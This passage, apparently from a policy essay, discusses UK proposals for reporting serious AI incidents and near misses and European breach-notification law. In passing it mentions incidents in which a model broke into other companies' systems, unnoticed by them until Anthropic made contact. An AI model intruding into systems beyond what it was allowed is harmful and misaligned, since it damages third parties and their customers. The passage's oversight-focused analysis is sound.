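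Britain may go further. In October, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that the government would consider how organisations should identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses, as part of its work on the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Reporting near misses would be valuable because evaluators could learn a lot from incidents that caused no known harm, such as UK AISI's. The government hasn't settled the details, and the bill may not cover evaluators because it focuses on essential services such as hospitals and utilities.

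European data protection law requires notice to individuals when a breach puts them at high risk. However, that duty generally falls on the organisation responsible for the data, which in these incidents would usually be the company that the model broke into. The two companies that Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed anything, so they couldn't have warned their customers until Anthropic contacted them. Developers can fix this without a new law by making prompt notice a condition of access to their models.
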